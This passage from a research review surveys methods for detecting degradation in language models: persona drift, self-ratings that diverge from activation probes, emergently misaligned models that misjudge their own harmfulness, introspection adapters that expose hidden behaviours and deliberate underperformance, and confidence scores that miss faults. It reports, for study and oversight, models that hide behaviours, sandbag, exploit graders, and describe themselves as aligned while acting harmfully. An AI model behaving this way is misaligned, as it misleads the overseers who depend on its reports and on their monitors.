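The likely reason is that the instructions describing the character were still in the prompt, so a model could answer the questionnaire from them rather than from its own behavior. An operator could have the same problem when asking a drifted assistant whether it is still acting as a helpful assistant, since its system message may describe it as one.

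The observers' ratings are also imperfect, since observers agreed with each other less as the conversations went on and were checked against human psychologists only on single short narratives. The conversation may also have offered fewer chances to show symptoms. In a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), observers' ratings fell in free conversations but showed no detectable fall in scripted ones. Even so, the models' self-ratings clearly differed from the observers' ratings. With no character assigned, models gave themselves an average score of 14.7 for a short narrative that observers scored at only 2.2.

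An outside monitor can correct this kind of drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which the models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full character description reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. A monitor that compared recent behaviour with early behaviour, and prompted the model to show more or less of specific traits, reduced drift by 87%. Some of that advantage may come from the scoring, because the monitor used the same 18 items that the judges used to measure drift.

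Intervening only once drift was detectable worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule. Knowing what had changed seemed to help more than knowing when it had changed, and a self-report that stays at its starting value gives no information about either.

### Ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus

These models had a written character to consult, but *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested self-reports about states that nobody had described to the model. The study used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Topics included everyday tasks and situations likely to bring out particular emotions.

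The researchers made a probe for each of four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they told the model to act happy and then sad while answering neutral questions, and used the direction that best separated the two sets of activations. After every turn, they asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9, and to rate the other states in the same way. They removed each rating question and its answer before the conversation continued.

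Over the ten turns, the models' average ratings of all four states rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points. Their probe scores rose for impulsivity but fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations for wellbeing, interest and focus. Most of the fall in the focus score came between the first turn and the second. The models' activations therefore moved towards sad, bored and distracted, while they rated themselves as increasingly happy, interested and focused.

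Ratings and probes might agree from one turn to the next even if their long-term trends differ, so the researchers tested this for each of the 32 combinations of model and state. In 13 of them, a higher probe score during the model's last reply went with a significantly higher rating. In those 13, the probe explained on average only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings.

They then read the probes at the token where the model begins to answer the rating question. Here the link was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and in those the probe explained 13.6% of the variance on average. The increase isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the two percentages cover different sets of combinations, but the average link was also stronger for all four states.

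The ratings aren't arbitrary, since steering a model along a probe's direction without changing the conversation moved its rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. On average, ratings differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between negative and positive steering. As a control, the researchers steered the two smallest Llama models along random directions, and in half of the cases some random direction had an effect at least as large as the probe's.

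The ratings also weren't specific to the state they were meant to measure. A rating was most strongly linked to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating was strongly linked to the interest probe (0.77) but barely to the wellbeing probe (0.10). The models' ratings of themselves resembled their ratings of the user almost as much as their ratings of "the assistant". A model may partly be rating the mood of the conversation and giving similar numbers to everyone in it.

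Larger models did no better at tracking the state before the question. Their ratings of different states were more distinct from each other, but the ratings for each state didn't match that state's probe any better.

### Why the question disturbs the measurement

A language model computes new activations at every token from all the text so far, so it has no single ongoing mood that an experimenter can measure at any time. A rating question becomes part of that text, and by the time the model starts its answer, its activations reflect the task of producing a number. A person asked whether they are concentrating has the same difficulty, because the question has just interrupted them.

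Martorell and Bianchi measured how much the rating question disturbed the probe scores. They compared the first token of the model's answer to that question with the first token of its reply when the conversation continued without it. Both tokens come straight after a user message, so the message is the only difference. The probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply, which mentions no feelings, shifted them just as much. Probe scores at the start of consecutive replies normally correlate at about 0.5, but the rating question reduced the correlation to 0.12.

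This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message. Together, the two results suggest that a routine status question could make a drifted model look normal just as it answers, though nobody seems to have tested this. A request for a number from 0 to 9 is a small, well-defined task, and such tasks tend to bring a drifted model back towards its usual persona. Asking a discarded copy, as Ding and colleagues did, keeps the question from affecting the conversation but doesn't solve this problem, because the copy also reads the question before answering.

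In principle, the model could still report its earlier state, because the activations from its last reply remain available to later attention steps. The bread experiment shows that models sometimes use these activations, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the ratings are based on them. An operator with access to the activations can avoid the problem by reading a probe before asking the model anything.

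That assumes the probe is right. The probes did pass two tests. Steering along them changed the tone of replies in a way an independent judge could recognise. Replies written under an instruction to respond in the happiest way possible, for example, also scored higher than replies written under the opposite instruction. The difference appeared in all 32 combinations and was significant in 31. But the probes come from models that were acting happy or sad, so they may capture the emotion a reply expresses rather than a separate state behind it. The reading after the question also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so part of the 13.6% may be the probe picking up the number the model is about to give.

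A weak link between rating and probe could therefore mean that the rating is wrong, that the probe is wrong, or that they measure different things. The researchers argue that a rating that doesn't track the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure of that reply's mood, which holds in all three cases. The study used a single wording, gave the models no chance to reason first, and ran them all at 4 bits, an impairment that could affect both measurements. It also doesn't establish what much larger models can do.

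### Models that know they have become harmful

Fine-tuning can cause lasting changes to a model's persona. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether such models can detect this change in themselves.

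They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then tried to undo the damage by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code. To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, took ten answers to each and counted only the worst. They also asked the models in four ways whether traits such as "harmful" or "evil" applied to them. In the least direct version, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

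| Stage, averaged over the three sizes | Measured harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, self-assessments correlated with measured bad behaviour (rank correlation 0.79), even though nobody had shown the models examples of their own bad behaviour.

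The repaired trivia models are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on self-assessment. Their self-assessment had almost returned to normal while their behaviour had recovered less than halfway. The largest model did recover well, from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller ones stayed more harmful than their own ratings suggested. A developer who asked them whether the repair had worked would have got a reassuring answer too early.

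### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) later found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that the match depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples. They then described an aligned and a misaligned AI system to each resulting model and asked it 150 times which one it resembled more.

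| Training examples | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten | Picks the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows described themselves as like the aligned system every time. They also rejected their harmful answers as not their own. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer out of two, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless and 14% if it was harmful. The finance model, by contrast, correctly picked 99% of its harmful answers but did no better than chance on its harmless ones.

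Counting the worst of ten answers makes these models look more consistently harmful than they are. If each answer to a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

This reaches 65% when $p$ is only about 10%. Differences between prompts can only raise the average rate needed, so the insecure-code model may give harmful answers as little as 10% of the time. If so, its description of itself as aligned would be wrong but not absurd. The same explanation doesn't work for the security model, because its 97% requires a harmful answer at least 30% of the time.

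The two studies' results also conflict less than they seem to. Weckauff and colleagues repeated the graded self-assessment from the earlier study. The three models that always chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on it, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had averaged 0.36. The self-reports had shifted in all these models, but not past the halfway point, so the shift didn't show up when the models had to choose between two descriptions.

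A developer who still has the original model can therefore learn more from a graded question than from a choice. It is less clear what score should raise an alarm. The realigned GPT-4.1 models averaged 0.14 and 0.23, but neither study measures how far harmless fine-tuning moves the score, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Self-reports as an expression of persona

A model might describe itself as harmful without examining anything inside itself. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, talking to the assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story the model is writing.

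Weckauff and colleagues apply this idea to emergent misalignment. Someone who gives reckless financial advice is more likely to be malicious in general. Training on such advice therefore makes the model more likely to write a malicious character, and that character gives harmful answers on other subjects. When asked whether it is harmful, the model answers yes because such a character would. This answer requires only an idea of the character, just as an author needs only an idea of a villain to write the villain's confession.

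On this view, the behaviour and the self-report match because they have a common cause. They stop matching when training changes one without the other, which may have happened with the code, security and legal examples. It is unclear why those three would be affected. Weckauff and colleagues found that the activation directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment are almost perpendicular in every model, which suggests that one can change without the other. This is fairly weak evidence, because most unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

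The persona account shows that an accurate self-report isn't enough to prove that a model has access to its own states, though it doesn't rule out such access. Binder and colleagues' comparison, in which a second model learns to predict the first model's behavior, would be a better test, but neither study of emergent misalignment used it.

Drift within a conversation could have the same explanation. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, as Llama moved away from the assistant end, it told a lonely user that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". Llama had no access to its past interactions, but a devoted companion in a story would say the same thing. For monitoring, it is safest to treat a self-report as one more sample of the model's behaviour, which may be informative but can't independently confirm the rest.

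### Introspection adapters

Models may need training to report on themselves better. In *Introspection Adapters*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an added component that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They made several hundred altered copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks.

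The adapter is a LoRA, the same lightweight kind of fine-tuning that Rivera and Africa used for steering awareness. The researchers attached the same adapter to one altered copy of the model after another, asked each copy a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and trained only the adapter to produce a correct first-person answer. A second stage used direct preference optimisation to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. The finished adapter is then attached to a fine-tuned model whose behaviour it was not trained to describe.

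They tested it on models unlike those in its training:

- **Models trained to hide a behaviour.** A benchmark called AuditBench has 56 of these. An investigating agent that could use the adapter and make ten guesses per model found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter itself described the behaviour correctly at least once in 50 of the 56.
- **Models secretly trained to answer harmful requests in code.** After another model had condensed the adapter's answers to five guesses, one of them was right 57.8% of the time. The answers mentioned the willingness to comply but never the code.
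- **A model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader.** With the adapter, it admitted 16 of its 52 behaviours. Without it, it admitted 2. It never stated the aim behind them.
- **Two models that deliberately underperform.** Ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from other altered models.

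A single claim of underperformance therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is underperforming. The details of these claims were also usually wrong. They tended to describe withholding correct answers unless given a password, a pattern from the adapter's training that didn't match the models' actual behaviour.

False reports are the method's main weakness. With the adapter attached, the original Llama often described behaviours from the adapter's training that it didn't have. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter model as a control, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary models is unknown. The mix of training examples also affects the adapter's reports. Including many copies with harmless roles lowered the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter became more likely to report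 good behaviour.

Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter draws out knowledge the models already have. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter at a single layer did 69% as well as the full one. Even adding one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Because that vector is the same for every altered copy, the information about which behaviour a copy has must come from the copy itself.

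That argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how the information reaches the answer. The vector might lead the model to examine its habits, or it might only lead it to talk about whatever its training has made most likely. Singh and colleagues' concern that such training produces a mechanism for only one task is unresolved, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection in the strict sense.

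The adapter still helps a developer with many fine-tuned versions of one model decide where to look. Building it takes a lot of compute, but applying it to each new version takes little. It works best on changes made after it was trained. When a hidden behaviour was already in the model from which the researchers built the adapter, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. The developer should also run the same questions on a version known to be harmless and discount any behaviour that the model also reports there. The tests covered only behaviours trained into the weights, so it is unknown whether an adapter would help a model report that a conversation had changed its persona.

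## Uncertainty and anomaly scores as warning signs

An operator can log numbers that a model already computes, such as the probability of each word it writes, and check them for signs of degradation without relying on the model's self-reports. A program could raise an alarm when confidence falls or when activations leave their usual range. This works only if those changes accompany degradation, and confidence often stays high while accuracy falls, though some scores respond to degradation better than others.

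### Six kinds of score

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The cheapest scores come from the output probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability of the most likely option. *Entropy* uses all the options and is higher when their probabilities $p_i$ are more evenly spread:

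$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94, while four equal probabilities give 1.39, the maximum for four options. For longer answers, a common score is the average log-probability of the tokens, which is the average surprise with its sign reversed. A model can look less certain than it is if it splits its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

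*Stated confidence* is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than estimates from repeated sampling. But in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, and underconfident on easy ones. If an impairment makes ordinary questions hard for a model, its stated confidence will probably fall less than its accuracy.

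*P(True)* is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "True". Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, report that models tend to be more confident in an answer, by up to 26%, when it appears as their own than when a user supplies the identical text. Presenting the answer as the user's reduces the overconfidence.

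Measuring agreement requires sampling several answers to the same question. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) describes *semantic entropy*, a method from Farquhar and colleagues that groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. If eight of ten answers are Paris, however worded, and two are Lyon, the entropy is 0.50.

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a vector of activations $h$ lies from normal ones. It uses the same average $\mu$ and variation $\Sigma$ of normal activations as the test for a known steering vector:

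$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Suppose one activation normally varies by about 10 and another, independently, by about 1. A shift of 5 gives a distance of 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second. Computing this score doesn't require guessing the direction of the disturbance.

Finally, a researcher can train a probe on a model's activations from answers marked right or wrong, then use the probe's output as the estimated chance that a new answer is right.

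| Score | What the operator needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Only the text | A few tokens |
| P(True) | Output probabilities | One short question |
| Agreement among samples | Only the text | Several complete answers |
| Distance from normal activations | Activations and a set of normal examples | Little |
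| Trained probe | Activations and answers marked right or wrong | Little, once trained |

### Earlier work on calibration

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether classifiers become less confident when their inputs change. The image tests used 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whatever method produced the confidence score. Temperature scaling, which corrects the probabilities using ordinary data, worked on ordinary images but failed on heavily distorted ones. Combining several separately trained networks worked best under distortion. Most methods still gave confident answers when networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on a dataset with no digits.

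Kadavath and colleagues were more optimistic about language models. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and code, and did so better when the model first saw several of its other attempts.

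They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". In models trained only on trivia, P(IK) partly predicted which maths and coding questions they would get right, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on those questions. P(IK) rose when relevant source material was added to the prompt, so it depended on the available information as well as the question.

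Both studies changed the inputs or tasks but left the model intact. An impairment can change the model even when the questions stay the same, so results on unfamiliar inputs may not carry over to an impaired model.

### How well models use their own confidence

A model may have a useful confidence signal and still not act on it. Ackerman (2025) tested this without asking models for self-reports in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented at ICLR 2026. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on a set of earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

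Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, using partial correlations to remove the influence of visible features such as a question's length and topic. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation between the decisions and being right never exceeded 0.3. The correlation with the entropy of the earlier answer reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Part of the gap arises because the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

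The models also relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Newer models tended to do better, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may have improved further.

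An operator who can read the model's probabilities has no reason to wait for the model to act on them. But a score that helps identify wrong answers when the system is working normally won't necessarily show that the whole system has got worse.

### Ranking answers and warning of a fault

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with 99% confidence on half of them and 81% on the rest. It is normally perfectly calibrated, but then a fault lowers its accuracy from 90% to 70% without changing its confidence.

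| Confidence | Answers | Right on a normal day | Right with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 455 |
| 81% | 500 | 405 | 245 |
| Average 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |

For ranking, AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones instead of impaired trials with normal ones. With only two confidence levels, it depends on how much more often right answers fall in the upper group than wrong ones do:

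$$\text{normal: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{495}{900} - \tfrac{5}{100}\right) = 0.75 \qquad \text{fault: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{455}{700} - \tfrac{45}{300}\right) = 0.75$$

The score ranks answers exactly as well as before, so sending the less confident half to a human reviewer still makes sense. But the confidence figures are identical on both days, so an alarm based on their average, or on any other summary of them, would detect the change no better than chance. The number of wrong answers among the 500 that skip review has risen from 5 to 45.

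*Expected calibration error* does reveal the fault, rising from 0 to 20 percentage points in this example. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. But calculating it requires knowing which answers are right, and an operator who knew that could count the errors instead.

Researchers have tried to estimate accuracy without marked answers. One method, which Guillory and colleagues call the difference of confidences, assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does, as *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) explains:

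$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{reference accuracy} - (\text{reference confidence} - \text{current confidence})$$

In the example, the estimate stays at 90%. A related method, average thresholded confidence, uses marked reference data to pick a confidence threshold, then estimates accuracy as the share of new answers above it. It fails here too, because the share above any threshold is the same on both days. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for data in tables, derives conditions under which a fall in average confidence tracks a fall in accuracy. One condition is that confidence still matches reality in a limited sense on the new data, and checking this requires marked answers.

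### Confidence after compression

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports a result close to the invented example, from simulating quantization in two small Qwen3 models. Each model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each presented with its four options in eight different orders. Guessing would give 25%. The last two columns below show what happens when the model's probabilities for each option are averaged over four orders before it picks an answer.

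| Model and weights | Accuracy | Confidence | Ranking AUROC | Accuracy, four orders | Confidence, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 16-bit | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.69 | 54.7% | 57.9% |
| 0.6 billion, 4-bit | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.56 | 47.7% | 39.1% |
| 0.6 billion, 3-bit | 25.4% | 76.7% | 0.50 | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| 1.7 billion, 16-bit | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.78 | 71.3% | 79.7% |
| 1.7 billion, 4-bit | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.75 | 66.7% | 74.8% |
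| 1.7 billion, 3-bit | 26.6% | 61.7% | 0.50 | 28.0% | 34.1% |

At 4 bits, the larger model lost 5.6 points of accuracy but only 1.2 points of confidence, and its confidence scores ranked answers almost as well as before. The smaller model grew *more* confident as its accuracy collapsed, so an operator can't assume that confidence will fall when a model degrades. At 3 bits, the larger model's confidence fell steeply enough to set off an alarm, but by then its scores could no longer rank answers at all.

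Averaging over option orders gave a much better warning. After quantization, the small model tended to pick whichever option came first, doing so 78% of the time at 4 bits. Any single answer looked confident, but averaging over different orders spread that confidence across all the options. For the 4-bit 1.7-billion-parameter model, the difference of confidences gives an estimated accuracy of 66.2% from single answers (the true figure was 61.8%) and 66.4% from four-order averages (the true figure was 66.7%). For the smaller model at 4 bits, the estimate from single answers misses the fault altogether (50.1% against a true 35.1%), while the estimate from averages exaggerates it (35.9% against a true 47.7%), which is the better mistake for an alarm.

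This check takes four runs per question, which could be practical on a sample of an operator's traffic. It worked because the damage made the models' answers inconsistent. A false note in an agent's memory could produce the same wrong answer every time, and agreement would stay high. Khan and colleagues used the simplest kind of quantization on two very small models, and more careful methods do less damage at 3 and 4 bits.

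In larger models, confidence sometimes falls along with accuracy, but it may also fall without a large loss of accuracy. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of five models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks. Accuracy usually fell by 1% to 4%, and average confidence changed little. When 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% on detecting toxic comments, its confidence fell by 13%, as an operator would hope. But 4-bit Mistral-7B's confidence fell by 10% on a test of common sense, and the paper doesn't list it among the models that lost much accuracy. Calibration got worse in the Qwen models and often better in Mistral, so a rule learned from one family may fail in another.

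Averages can also hide many changed answers. Dutta and colleagues, as summarised in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), found that 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong under quantization even when overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that average calibration figures can hide a change in the gap between a model's confidence in its right answers and its confidence in its wrong ones.

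AUROC seems to hold up better under mild quantization than more elaborate measures of confidence do. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at roughly 5 bits and at 16. The AUROC of its confidence stayed between 0.62 and 0.71 in every subject, and ranked the four subjects in the same order at both precisions. The order changed greatly under the *M-ratio*, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of how well the model does the task, with Arts moving from last to first. Cacioli had used M-ratios from the quantized model to choose which subject needed extra training, then tested the trained model at 16 bits, where the training didn't help. With only four subjects, the orders would match by chance one time in 24, so the stable AUROC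 ranking needs confirming in other models.

Pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them, can break the warning signal itself. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which pruning disrupted the internal features that lie detectors rely on. An operator who plans to monitor a compressed model with a probe should therefore retest the probe after compression.

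### Long tasks, missing text and steering

Models working on long tasks are overconfident too. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents gave a confidence figure with each action. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, so the agents had detected some of the trouble, though late. Early confidence also distinguished poorly between successful and failing runs, so subtracting a fixed amount from every figure wouldn't help identify the failing ones.

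A model can remain confident after losing text it needs, as happens in compaction. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) describes gradually cutting the context. In one group of questions, accuracy fell to 5% while confidence remained at 52%. Entropy closely tracked the loss of accuracy, so whether the warning works can depend on how the operator measures uncertainty. Wrong text is harder to deal with than missing text because the model can be confident in what the text says. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found a risk of confident false answers when the context was misleading.

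Reasoning for longer doesn't reliably fix this. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made accuracy fall sharply while confidence stayed high.

Steering can change a model's confidence directly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B, which could decline to answer questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. From the first condition to the second, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 14 to about 43 per 100 questions asked, mostly because the model attempted questions it would otherwise have declined.

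The interference in that experiment acts on the signal that should give the warning. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows that intervening on activations can also improve that signal. Suppressing a direction linked to overconfidence improved calibration in several models, but beyond a moderate strength the benefit levelled off or reversed. When someone may have tampered with the activations, a confidence score that depends on them is therefore not reliable evidence that the model is working properly.

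### Gnosis and other error-predicting probes

Trained probes rank answers better than confidence does, at least on material like their training data. The most developed example is Gnosis, by Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*. It adds about 5 million parameters to a model whose own weights stay fixed, and it works as follows:

1. It collects the final-layer activations for the whole prompt and answer, and the attention patterns from every layer.
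2. It shrinks both to a fixed size, so that a long answer takes about as much work to check as a short one.
3. One small network summarises the activations and another summarises the attention patterns.
4. A last network combines the two summaries into the probability that the answer is right.

For training, the researchers had each model answer about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, and marked the answers automatically. This cost about $25 for the largest model, which has 20 billion parameters. The table shows ranking AUROC for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B.

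| Method | Competition maths | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the last token only | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork, a separate judge with 8 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis has a smaller advantage on academic questions, which weren't in the training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model used as a judge, scored higher than Gnosis on the trivia answers (0.90) and on the 20-billion-parameter model's maths (0.92 against 0.85).

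Gnosis can also spot failing reasoning early. After seeing 40% of an answer, it predicted the outcome about as well as the last-token probe and the Skywork judge did from the complete answer, even though it was trained only on complete answers. An operator could then stop a failing answer or pass the question to a stronger model. The contrast with the overconfident agents in *Last Step Matters* is probably due to differences in both the signal and the task. Those agents stated their confidence in words, and their success could depend on later steps and tool results, whereas an unfinished maths solution may already contain the mistake that makes it fail.

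Ghasemabadi and Niu didn't impair any of the models in these tests, so it is unknown whether the average Gnosis score would fall with a fault. A probe trained on a healthy model learns what errors look like in that model's activations, and an impairment may change what they look like. Gnosis does tolerate some change in the network. A version trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked the maths answers of a related 4-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.93, nearly as well as a version trained on the larger model (0.96). It worked less well between models that write in different styles. Ghasemabadi and Niu also left out responses without a valid final answer, and a badly impaired model may produce many of those.

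Studies disagree on whether trained predictors still outperform plain confidence scores when the questions change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that trained predictors mostly learn which kinds of question are easy, and that they did substantially worse than the plain average log-probability on new kinds. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a probe judged whether a coding model's verdict on a program was right. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed, but remained slightly above the 0.64 for confidence. The results may differ because the small-model predictors learned from the questions, while the coding probe read the model's activations as it judged the program. Operators would do well to log a plain confidence score alongside any probe, since the two are likely to fail under different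 conditions.

### Unusual inputs and impaired systems

A distance score measures how unusual the activations are, so it can raise false alarms and miss real failures. A user who writes in Welsh verse may push the activations far from normal and still get an excellent answer. A false account number in an agent's notes can lead to a wrong payment while the activations remain ordinary. Like models' reports of injected thoughts, the score doesn't distinguish odd prompts from altered activations.

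*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that changes in the input images didn't always lower performance, and that a score based on the model's output confidence tracked the losses more directly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, notes that most research on detecting such changes never assesses whether they do harm. Even a change inside the model can be harmless. Izawa and colleagues' probe recognised 8-bit weights almost perfectly from the activations, yet 8-bit rounding lowered the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' models by less than one point.

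A mild fault may be hard to detect in a single answer but clear in the average of many. If a residual stream has 4,096 numbers and normal activations follow a bell curve in every direction, the squared distance $D^2$ of a normal answer averages 4,096 and varies by about 90 from answer to answer. A fault that shifts the activations by a distance of 5 adds only 25 on average, which is too little to notice. Averaging the activations over $n$ answers before measuring the distance cancels much of the normal variation. When the result is rescaled so that normal variation is still about 90, the fault adds $25n$. With 100 answers it adds 2,500, far more than the normal variation.

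The same averaging also makes every ordinary change in use easy to detect. If students return from holidays and a tenth of the traffic becomes homework, the average activations will shift and set off the alarm although nothing is wrong. Comparing the live system with a healthy copy on the same texts avoids this problem.

### Reference sets that go out of date

Every score in this section needs a record of what is normal, and that record can become outdated when users change, the operator rewrites the system message, or the model is replaced with a new version. A list of difficult questions can also become outdated. Khan and colleagues measured how often each question's answer changed when the options moved. In the smaller model, the questions that were unstable at 16 bits were mostly not those unstable at 4 bits (correlation 0.20). The overlap was greater in the larger model (0.64).

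An operator who deliberately changes a model can recalibrate its confidence threshold afterward. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold chosen to keep the error rate below 10%. The error rate stayed below 10% at 16, 8 and 4 bits because the threshold was reset at each precision. A threshold carried over from the 16-bit version would not have guaranteed this. The share of questions the models answered varied more with precision than the error rate did.

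Measuring again after an accidental fault has the opposite effect, because it records the fault as normal. Updating the reference automatically is especially risky. Suppose an alarm compares this week's average score with last week's and goes off when it drops by 5 points. A fault that lowers the score by 2 points a week will take it from 90 to 70 in ten weeks without triggering the alarm. If the alarm instead used a fixed reference from the day the system passed its tests, it would go off in the third week.

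## Setting up monitoring and deciding how far to trust self-report

Researchers deliberately caused most of the faults described so far, so they knew when each one began. An operator has to discover that something is wrong, often from weak and conflicting signs. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse, and Anthropic's postmortem explains how they were found.

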